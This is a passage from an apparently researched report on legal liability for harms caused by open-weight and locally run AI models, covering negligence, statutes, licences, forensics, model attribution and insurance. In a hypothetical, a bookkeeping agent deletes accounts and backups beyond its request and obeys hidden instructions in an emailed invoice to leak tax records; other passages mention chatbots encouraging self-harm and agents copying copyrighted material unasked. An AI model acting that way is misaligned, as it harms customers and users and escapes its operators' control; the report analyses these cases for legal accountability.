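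Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GZERO that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. A company that deploys a model may then have a claim against the model's developer, though much depends on how the company has fine-tuned it. This claim may be worth little to an app maker that uses a free model, because its only agreement with the developer is usually an open licence that disclaims liability. Courts enforce such terms more readily between businesses than against an injured consumer.

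Some victims are suing the developer of the underlying model. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that a class action over sexual images of children now includes Stability AI, which developed the Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the suit covers people whose real childhood images were used to make such content through apps built on Stability AI's models. The plaintiffs allege that the company removed stronger safety restrictions to attract more users. If they can prove that, the company can't easily argue that it supplied a sound component that others misused.

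### The hobbyist

Ramakrishnan uses the example of a hobbyist to show why courts should be careful about extending product liability to people with no commercial motive. A developer gives away a model that will tell users where to find nearby tall buildings, even after they show clear signs of being suicidal. The hobbyist downloads the model, builds it into an application and puts that online for anyone to use.

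It may seem fair to hold the developer strictly liable for a resulting death, even if it had no commercial motive. But if courts dropped the commercial requirement, strict liability would seem to cover the hobbyist too, who also distributed the model. Ramakrishnan finds the hobbyist's liability much less plausible. The hobbyist has little influence over the developer and no customers among whom to spread the cost. The one traditional reason for strict liability that might apply is that the victim may be unable to recover compensation from anyone else.

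Courts could make an exception to the commercial requirement for hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan warns that each exception would make the law less predictable. Keeping the requirement seems better, because negligence still covers the worst cases. A hobbyist who learns that the application is giving suicidal users directions to tall buildings and leaves it online has failed to take reasonable care, even if nobody paid for it. A hobbyist who starts charging a few dollars a month may also have become a commercial seller without realizing it.

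## What is the person or company running the model responsible for?

Someone who deliberately hurts people with a local model is liable for the harm and usually guilty of a crime, as they would be with any other tool. Careless users can be liable too, and companies are also liable for their staff's carelessness. A company that runs a model on its own hardware becomes responsible for precautions that a provider might otherwise take, and has fewer others to share the blame with. When the user is the victim, their own mistakes can reduce their compensation, though a teenager's mistakes should rarely reduce it by much.

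### Users who mean to cause harm

The intruder in the misuse case has committed an ordinary computer crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American federal law from 1986, forbids knowingly sending a program or command that intentionally damages a computer without permission. Making data unavailable counts as damage. A first offence that disrupts medical care carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury. The law applies whether a person or a model wrote the commands.

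The Act also lets the clinic sue the intruder for its financial losses, which it probably couldn't recover from the developer in negligence. The clinic can't use the Act against the developer, because Congress excluded claims over negligently designed software. The patient has an ordinary tort claim against the intruder, who can't call the break-in a superseding cause because it was his own act.

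Intent is harder to prove when an agent chooses its own methods. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents because the law doesn't treat them as persons. Mukherjee and Chang fear that the system's independence will shield the people behind it from liability.

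They suggest that courts examine the goals the system pursued for evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions for evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safety measures for evidence of how careful they were. This seems more useful for judging a company that designed an agent than a person who downloaded one, because the goals that someone else trained into a model reveal little about what the user wanted. The user's instructions are better evidence of that. If the intruder told the agent to get into the clinic's records by any means, his intent is plain even if the agent worked out how.

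### Laws against the models themselves

British law already banned sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but not models fine-tuned to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers programs and "information in electronic form", which would include a file of weights.

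The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but the offence was still not in force on 25 August. Under section 255, ministers decide when it takes effect.

The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove online abuse images, found a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims.

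A ban on possession suits local models because the police may find the model on someone's computer without being able to prove that the person made an image with it. Someone who received the file without asking for it has a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who had no reason to suspect what it was. But the police still need a reason to search the computer. The Act also provides for border officers to make travellers whom they reasonably suspect of carrying abuse images unlock their devices. The officers' quick scan detects only known images, so it would miss a model.

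The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act's wording mostly supports this, because the person must have made or adapted the model to create these images. Developers of a general image generator are probably safe even if they expect some users to retrain it. An online service that unknowingly stores a model made or adapted for this purpose is also safe if it removes the file promptly once it finds out.

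The law on fake intimate images of adults focuses on the people who make the images and those who supply the tools. Creating such an image, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). A user can therefore commit a crime at home without sharing the result. New offences also cover "nudification" tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance on them for the police. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions people who make, adapt or supply these tools, but not people who only possess them.

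Banning possession of hacking models in the same way would be a mistake, because security testers have good reasons to use them. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, obtaining a program or data is a crime if the person means to use it to break into computers. The intruder would commit that offence by downloading the altered model, while a tester could download the same file for authorised work.

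### A careless firm

Suppose a California bookkeeping firm with eight employees runs an open-weight model on an office computer. The model works as an agent that can edit customer accounts and send email. An employee asks it to remove duplicate records, and it deletes the accounts of 40 customers with similar names, along with the backups. A month later, an outsider emails the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the outsider other customers' tax records.

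According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's general rule is that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. Their responsibility is smaller if the victim was careless too. So the customers' lawyers would ask what a careful firm would have done before giving the agent access.

| Precaution | Effect on the deletion | Effect on the leak |
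|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on a copy of the data | Would probably reveal that it confuses similar names | Helps only if the tests include hostile emails |
| Limit the agent's permissions | An employee approves each deletion, and the agent can't reach the backups | The agent can't send files outside the firm |
| Keep logs that the agent can't alter | Show which accounts to restore | Show whose records left the firm |
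| Update the software around the model | May fix a known bug | May block a known attack |

Limited permissions are the most important of these because they still work when the model misbehaves. A court might also expect the firm to have an employee approve deletions. Suppose these checks take an hour a month and cost $600 a year. Without them, there is a 3% chance each year of a mistake that costs customers $80,000, which is an expected loss of $2,400. If the checks would catch three-quarters of such mistakes, they would prevent $1,800 of expected loss a year. Under the Hand formula, the firm is negligent if it omits them, because they cost less than the loss they would prevent.

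The firm should also choose its model carefully. It would struggle to defend giving GLM-5.3 full access, since the model repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. Updating the model is less straightforward than updating the software around it, because a new version may have new faults. A careful firm would watch for reports of problems and test a new version on copied data before switching.

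The customers lost data and money but weren't physically injured, so a negligence claim may fail for the same reason as the clinic's. But unlike the clinic, they have a contract with the party they want to sue, so they can argue that the firm promised to keep their records safe. If the firm were in the European Union, individual customers could also claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for harm caused by a breach of its rules, which include a duty to protect personal data against accidental loss. The firm would not be liable if it proved that it was in no way responsible for what happened.

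Because the firm ran the model itself, it has no hosting provider that might share liability for the leak. If a provider had processed the data and shared responsibility, the GDPR would have let customers claim the full amount from either company, and the firm could then have recovered the provider's share. With a local model, the firm would have to blame the developer or the app maker, who would reply that the firm gave the agent too much access.

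This loss may matter less than it seems, since providers commonly limit their liability to business customers. A local model also keeps tax records off another company's servers, which is a sensible precaution. If an outside contractor set up the agent carelessly, the firm can try to recover some of its losses from the contractor.

### Employers and their staff

An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if the owners did nothing wrong. Mukherjee and Chang explain that under a rule called respondeat superior, companies are liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment. The bookkeeping firm therefore can't escape a negligence claim just because one employee set up the agent badly.

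If an employee installs a local model without permission in order to finish invoices faster, the firm is probably still liable for harm the model causes, because the employee is doing the firm's work despite breaking a company rule. If the employee instead used the office computer at night to break into a former partner's email, the firm would normally be liable only for its own carelessness, such as ignoring earlier complaints about the employee.

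The rule doesn't make the firm liable for the agent as if the agent were an employee, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't be employed. The customers still have to show that a person was careless or that the firm broke a promise, unless lawmakers adopt proposals to make operators liable without fault.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't distinguish between hosted and local models, or between free and paid ones. The law firm Baker Botts says that it took effect on 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had tried to use this defence.

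The California Assembly gave AB 316 its final approval by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

Under the ban, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bookkeeping firm can't argue that it owes nothing because the agent deleted the accounts on its own, but it can argue that it tested the agent carefully and that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

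The statute therefore does little about Mukherjee and Chang's main worry, that an agent's independence makes harm look unforeseeable. The customers also still have to prove negligence. The statute probably helps most by stopping defendants from inviting jurors to blame a machine that nobody can sue. It applies only to civil cases, so someone on trial for a crime can still argue that the agent acted on its own. That seems right when the crime requires intent.

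### When the user is the victim

A developer sued by an injured user often argues that the user was partly to blame. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

Most American states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. An adult who suffers a $1 million loss and is 30% to blame receives $700,000. An adult who is 60% to blame for the same loss receives $400,000 in California, but nothing in the many states that reject claims from people who are mostly at fault. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally reject a negligence claim if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury at all.

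In the malfunction case, a court would compare the teenager with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Few such children would realise after weeks of conversation that the chatbot was making them worse, so the teenager's share of the fault should be small or zero. The developer might do better to argue that deliberate self-harm is a superseding cause. Courts traditionally took that view of suicide, although many now allow exceptions. The argument should fail if the developer was careless in not testing whether the chatbot would encourage self-harm.

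The result could change if a parent had installed the program. A parent who expected a harmless homework helper probably wasn't careless, but one who had read the conversations and done nothing might be. Suppose a California jury finds the developer negligent, assigns it 70% of the fault and the parent 30%, and awards $800,000 for medical costs and $1 million for pain and suffering. The developer must pay all the medical costs but only 70% of the award for pain and suffering, for a total of $1.5 million. The teenager could recover the other $300,000 only from the parent.

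European law is more favorable to the teenager. Under Article 13 of the new Product Liability Directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. Children aren't responsible for their parents, so the parent's carelessness shouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

A developer can also argue assumption of risk, meaning that the user knew about a particular danger and chose to accept it. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but that doesn't mean they know a particular chatbot might encourage self-harm. The argument is stronger against an adult who downloads a model with its refusals removed, reads a warning about dangerous answers, and follows the model's advice on mixing chemicals. In many states, even this stronger argument would reduce the adult's damages rather than defeat the claim.

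If the injured user altered the model, the developer could rely on *Robinson* in New York but would have a harder time in many other states. Ordinary use, such as the teenager giving the chatbot a name or asking it to play a character, shouldn't count as alteration. Switching off a self-harm filter after a clear warning would weaken the claim more. But if the program automatically downloaded a compressed copy of the model, it would be unfair to hold that against a teenager who didn't know what compression was.

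### What the licences say

Developers also use licences to shift risk onto users. An indemnity clause goes further than a disclaimer, because it requires the user to cover the developer's costs when someone else makes a claim. The licences of three well-known open-weight models differ considerably:

| Model | Developer's liability | Limits on use | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT licence) | Excluded entirely | None | None |
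| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (Apache 2.0 licence) | Excluded, unless the law requires otherwise | A separate policy requires users to obey the law | Applies only to redistributors that offer their own warranty or accept extra liability |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (Meta's own licence) | Excludes lost profits and indirect losses; users accept the risks of using the model | Bans many uses, including crime, malicious code and self-harm | Users must cover other people's claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model |

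All three licences also provide the model "as is", which means the developer doesn't promise that it works or is safe. Under Meta's licence, an injured user might still claim direct losses such as medical bills, though Meta would point out that the user had agreed to accept the risks. Meta could even argue that the teenager broke its rules by using the model in connection with self-harm, but a rule meant to protect vulnerable people shouldn't defeat a vulnerable person's claim.

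There are several other reasons a licence might not stop the teenager. The free program may never have displayed it, and American minors can cancel most contracts. Many courts refuse to let a company escape liability for gross negligence. In the European Union, a licence can't exclude a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

The clinic and its patient are in a stronger position because they never accepted the licence, and the developer and the intruder can't agree between themselves to remove a stranger's right to sue. For the same reason, the bookkeeping firm's licence doesn't bind its customers. But strangers generally can't enforce the licence either. If the intruder used Llama to attack the clinic, he broke Meta's rules and Meta has a complaint against him, but the clinic still has to rely on tort law or a statute.

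An indemnity can change who ultimately pays, but it doesn't prevent a stranger from suing the developer. If the bookkeeping firm's agent used Llama 3.1 and the customers sued Meta over the leak, Meta could ask the firm to cover its legal bills and any damages. Courts often interpret such clauses narrowly, and may not make the firm pay for Meta's own negligence unless the clause clearly covers it.

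Meta would recover little from an intruder who has no money or whom it can't identify. The clause is a more serious risk for the bookkeeping firm, which has a known address and some assets, and probably didn't read the licence before an employee downloaded the model.

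## Can a victim prove which model caused the harm, and collect damages?

The family in the malfunction case can probably prove which model was involved, because they have the computer it ran on. The clinic in the misuse case probably can't unless the police find the intruder and seize his computer. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a piece of text or code alone which open-weight model wrote it. Even a victim who wins may collect little, since the intruder may have no money and the developer may be in another country.

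### Finding the intruder

The clinic starts with the internet address the attack came from. It can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the internet provider reveal the customer behind the address. But intruders often go through other people's computers, as whoever breached the South Korean banks did, so that customer may be another victim.

If the intruder used a hosted model, the provider's records offer a second way to trace them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing harmful agents with a "canary", a distinctive marker that the agent reads. The marker reaches the provider along with everything else the agent reads, and the provider can then search its records for the marker to find the session and the account. With a local model, the marker stays on the intruder's machine and no provider has records to search. Copyright owners have the same difficulty, as Moody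 (2026) points out in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*.

### What a seized computer shows

A home computer can hold as much evidence as a provider's server, depending on the program used to run the model. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs on clean Windows and Linux machines, gave each the same ten prompts, shut the machines down and searched the disks. The versions tested date from August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

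| Program | What the disk contained |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and answers, with times and the model's name |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed into its command line, but no answers |
| llama.cpp, in interactive mode | No prompts or answers |

The model's files are evidence too. For each part of a model, Ollama stores a hash, a long number calculated from the contents. If it matches the hash of a published file, the investigator knows which version was on the machine. That doesn't prove the intruder used this model in the attack, because many enthusiasts keep several.

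If the intruder used an agent, the record will be messier than a chat log. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists the likely evidence in a case where an agent publishes a personal attack on someone: configuration files, scheduled tasks, the operator's prompts and records of switching between models. The prompts would matter most to the clinic, since they show what the intruder told the agent to do.

The teenager's family is in a much better position. If the free program saved conversations as LM Studio does, they have the whole exchange, and an expert can load the same weights and replay it many times to see how often the chatbot encourages self-harm. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with the weights can also compare them with a known good copy and look for hidden tampering,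 though such methods are often approximate in large models. Without the weights, an investigator struggles to tell a fault in the model from a problem with what someone typed into it.

The family must still show that the conversation caused the injury. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI, in its answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents, alleged that he had a pre-existing mental illness. The developer of a local model would look for the same defence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation will decide many of the current suits over hosted chatbots, where the conversations are already on record.

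### Identifying a model from its output

If the police never find the intruder, the clinic has only what he left behind, such as a ransom note and some scripts.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports how well leading models identified the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The leading models usually mistook Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, perhaps because some developers train their models on other models' output. A clinic harmed by a Moonshot model could therefore sue Anthropic by mistake if it relied on this method.

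Specialised detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar text. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a separate copy of a language model to the writing of each of five model families, then attributed each new text to the family whose copy predicted it best. This identified the right family 99.7% of the time when the kind of text and the model version were both familiar, but 74% when both were new, compared with 20% for guessing. A 74% chance would satisfy a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not. But the detector always chooses one of its five families, which don't include DeepSeek or GLM, so it would attribute text from either to the wrong family.

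Code may be even harder to trace to a particular model. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked commercial language models whether they had written particular pieces of code. The models scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When asked which of two solutions a named model had written, they did well on some pairs and were consistently wrong on others. A purpose-built detector might do better than these general-purpose models.

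American federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method behind it is unreliable, and the method's known error rate is one factor they consider. If an expert's detector is right 99.7% of the time in one setting and 74% in another, the expert would have to explain which figure applies to a ransom note.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer could make identification easier by building a watermark into the weights. In *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), the developer alters the model's last layer so that it slightly favours certain words in certain contexts, and keeps the original layer secret. To check a text, the developer compares how likely it is under each version. The detector caught at least 99% of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Compressing the model to 4 bits made almost no difference, but after a watermarked Llama 2 model was fine-tuned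 to follow instructions, detection fell to 70% on instruction-following answers.

An earlier watermark weakened faster. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) detected 92% of watermarked texts at first, 70% after 300 steps of further fine-tuning, and 37% after 1,500. The two later figures come from a looser test, which wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts instead of 1%.

Even the weakest of these results could help the clinic. Suppose five models are equally likely to have written the ransom note, and only one has the watermark. In 1,000 such cases, that model would have written 200 of the notes, and the detector would flag 74 of them. It would also wrongly flag 40 of the other 800. A flagged note would therefore have a 65% chance of coming from the watermarked model, which is enough for a civil claim. But the detector would miss most of that model's notes, and the developer would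 challenge the 5% false-positive rate because Xue and colleagues set their threshold using human writing. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't a formal statistical test and gives no error rate for an individual case.

OpenStamp also can't protect weights that are already public. The developer runs the detector, so the clinic would need the defendant's cooperation or a court order. A developer that expects lawsuits has little reason to add a watermark that helps plaintiffs, although it might want one to catch competitors copying its model.

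A fingerprint is usually a secret question that only one model answers in a particular way. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived compression and ordinary fine-tuning. But Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten fingerprinting schemes without making the models much less useful. Checking a fingerprint also requires querying the model, so it can identify a renamed model inside an app but can't show which model wrote a ransom note.

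### Would the break-in have happened anyway?

Suppose the police do find the computer, and it shows which model the intruder used. The clinic must then prove that the break-in wouldn't have happened without that model. Its experts could build a copy of the clinic's network and test every model available at the time against it. Say the intruder's model gets in on 40 of 100 attempts and the next best on 10. If he made only one attempt, his choice of model probably mattered. But someone with a local model can let it run all week, and in 20 independent attempts, the weaker model would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once. The developer would argue that the intruder would only have needed a few more nights with a weaker model.

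The clinic must also connect the break-in to what the developer did wrong. Suppose the developer should have tested the model for three more months. If it would have published the same weights after testing, and the intruder struck a year later, the missing tests may have made no difference to the break-in. But if testing would have led a software company to fix the flaw he used, it would have prevented the break-in. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this link will often be too hard to prove, and favours strict liability partly for that reason.

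Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the extra dose caused the disease. The appeals court held that when carelessness makes a type of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't turn back to search for a crewman who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though a search might well have failed.

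Strong evidence of carelessness can therefore make up for weak evidence of causation. If the clinic finds an email in which an engineer warned that the model could break into hospitals, a judge is more likely to let the jury decide whether the release caused the harm. Such an email doesn't help if the clinic can't tell whose model was used.

### Five possible models

Suppose the patient has lost $1 million, one of five interchangeable models must have been involved, and all five developers were careless. There is a 20% chance that any given model was involved. The patient has to show that a particular developer's model was more likely than not involved, so the claim fails against all five, even though one of their models contributed to the injury.

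California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. Many companies had made the drug from the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made her mother's pills. If a court applied this rule to the five models, a developer with 40% of the market would owe the patient $400,000.

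Market-share liability fits language models badly. DES pills were chemically identical, so a company's market share was a fair measure of the risk it had created. Models differ in their hacking ability and in what they refuse to do, and nobody knows how many criminals use each one. The intruder might also have used a hosted model, or no model. Some states reject market-share liability even for DES. New York accepts it for DES but refused to extend it to guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, partly because guns aren't interchangeable and their makers hadn't all behaved the same way.

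*Sindell* would fit better if five modifiers had published nearly identical altered copies of GLM-5.3. The patient wouldn't need *Sindell* to sue Z.AI, since Z.AI developed the model that all five copies are based on. The case would help only against the modifiers, who are the hardest defendants to find.

Courts could also draw on asbestos cases, which Ramakrishnan considers the most important example of courts relaxing proof of causation. Few workers could show whose fibres had caused their cancer, so courts often let them recover damages from a manufacturer whose asbestos had added to their risk. An intruder may similarly use several AI models for different stages of a break-in, as the South Korean attacker did, and each may contribute to the harm. However, a break-in doesn't build up over years as asbestos exposure does.

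Lawmakers could go further by borrowing from Superfund, the American system for cleaning up polluted land, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests. Under Superfund, each contributor pays a share, and any contributor that claims to owe less must show it. The paper also notes that the American vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, with no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. European courts can already presume a causal link in some difficult product cases.

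### The advantage of being hard to trace

Ramakrishnan points out that the difficulty of tracing downloaded models gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release, and that strict liability handles the problem worse than negligence does. An example with invented figures shows why:

| | Downloadable weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $50 million | $10 million |
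| Share of the harm that victims can trace | 10% | 90% |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $5 million | $9 million |
| Developer's expected payment under negligence, if only publishing the weights is careless | $5 million | $0 |

Under strict liability, this developer would pay $4 million less if it chose the release that does five times as much harm. Under negligence, it would pay $5 million more for the same choice, because a careful developer that hosts its model owes nothing.

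Ramakrishnan is right about the direction of the incentive, but negligence corrects it only if juries find the open release careless and at least some victims can trace the harm to the model. If no victim can, a developer that publishes the weights pays no damages under either rule. Better tracing would also correct the incentive under strict liability. In this example, publishing the weights would become the more expensive choice once victims could trace more than 18% of the harm. Watermarks and relaxed rules of proof may therefore matter more here than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

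### Defendants without money or names

The clinic and the patient may easily win against the intruder and still collect nothing. American bankruptcy law generally doesn't cancel debts for deliberate and malicious injury, so he can owe them for life, but that helps them little if he never earns much. Home insurance won't normally pay for harm he intended.

The modifier may be known only by a username. The clinic can ask a court to order the repository to hand over an email address and login records, but these may not identify the person. The modifier's writing might offer another clue. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single comment by a very active Reddit user, could name the account 69% of the time. Such a match might tell investigators where to look, but it would be weak proof in court, and the same method threatens people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

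A developer can also be unable to pay if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines one with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and three safety programmes it could adopt. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is the price of the programme plus, if it would be liable, the chance of losing $5 billion:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
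|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest choice is the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if that were enough to avoid liability, which supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when a developer could go bankrupt. But the public would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive programme too, but on these figures, even if courts required it, the developer would save money by adopting the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

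### Developers abroad

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American court can hear a claim against a foreign company only if it has authority over that company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine had injured a New Jersey worker. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the company in New Jersey, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor and hadn't targeted that state. A developer that puts weights online for the whole world would make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the developer also sold hosted access to customers in the victim's state.

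A victim who wins in an American court may still struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, as a court in Wuhan did in 2017, but a victim can't count on it. It is more practical to collect from the company's assets in the United States, such as a bank account or payments from American customers.

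Lawsuits over defective Chinese drywall show that victims can collect damages from a foreign company, though slowly. Homeowners sued Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, over wallboard that gave off corrosive gases. The company at first ignored the case, then disputed the court's authority and lost. In 2014 it failed to appear at a hearing about its assets, and the judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. It agreed in 2019 to pay $248 million, about ten years after the litigation began. A large company like Alibaba, which has American investors and customers, has a lot to lose from such an order, but a small developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the United States could ignore one.

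### Insurance that excludes AI

Insurance often makes it worthwhile to sue a small company. General liability policies typically pay if the business accidentally injures someone, so a teenager hurt by a small company's companion app might collect from the company's insurer.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", which would include local models as well as hosted ones. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the wording could spread widely, and reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced its own exclusion,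 which it labels "absolute". By July, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal (2026) was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the Verisk forms.

The exclusions could be broad. They apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* cites two lawyers who explain that this phrase requires only a causal connection. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay for a building failure that began with an error in an AI-assisted drawing, even if an employee had checked the drawing. Courts have yet to settle how broadly to read the phrase, and they usually interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor.

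The clinic's best chance of prompt payment may be its own cyber insurance, if it has any, because a policy that covers lost income after a break-in generally doesn't require the clinic to identify the intruder or his model. Its general liability policy is less certain to pay. If the patient sues the clinic for poor security and that policy excludes injuries arising out of generative AI, the insurer might argue that the exclusion applies because the intruder used it. A court might limit the exclusion to AI that the clinic itself used. If it didn't, the clinic's evidence against the developer would help the insurer avoid paying.

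## Should developers be liable without fault, or protected from lawsuits?

A general rule of strict liability would stop some open-weight releases that do more good than harm, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only a little of the benefit. A general shield against lawsuits would often leave the patient in the misuse case unable to sue anyone who could pay. Narrower versions of both look better, especially if a fund compensates the people who lose the right to sue.

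### The case for strict liability

Someone who sets off dynamite has to pay if the rubble hits a person, however careful they were, and so does the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that developers of the most advanced AI should pay on similar terms. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

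The other main argument for strict liability is that fault is too hard to prove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main weaknesses in current law. The patient in the misuse case would have to find out what the developer tested, what it knew, and what a careful competitor would have done. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that courts have no settled industry standards to measure a developer against. Under strict liability, the patient would mainly have to prove that the model caused the harm.

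Strict liability could also remove one reason for developers to avoid testing their models. One commenter on the July 2026 forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that, under negligence law, an alarming test result can become evidence against the developer that ordered the test. Developers would still worry about such results under strict liability if they could lead to punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish and deter.

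The limits on punitive damages are the other weakness on Weil's list. The argument for loosening them is that some disasters are too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and the developer has $5 billion. The developer would be unable to pay $95 billion of the catastrophe's damages, so the public would face an expected loss of $95 million. A court could make the developer take that loss into account by adding $950 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. But that is 95 times the harm done, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The method also works only if victims can trace the smaller accidents to the model.

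Weil takes the argument about fault further in a July 2026 manuscript, writing that some failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release the model can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge remarked that if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. A developer that told a jury it had no way to make its model safe would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good answer on the law, but it doesn't make carelessness cheaper to prove.

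### Strict liability for published weights

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023), then at a research organisation called the Legal Priorities Project, suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of weights that they publish or that someone steals from them. Criminals already know they are breaking the law and often can't pay. The developer decides whether criminals can get the weights, and can't take the weights back afterwards.

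Arnold warned that if developers were liable only when their weights were stolen, they could avoid liability by publishing them.

Arnold's rule would help the patient a great deal. The patient wouldn't have to show that the developer released the model carelessly, and Congress could stop the developer from blaming the intruder. A separate recommendation would make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, which in American policy includes healthcare. But the patient would still have to prove which model the intruder used.

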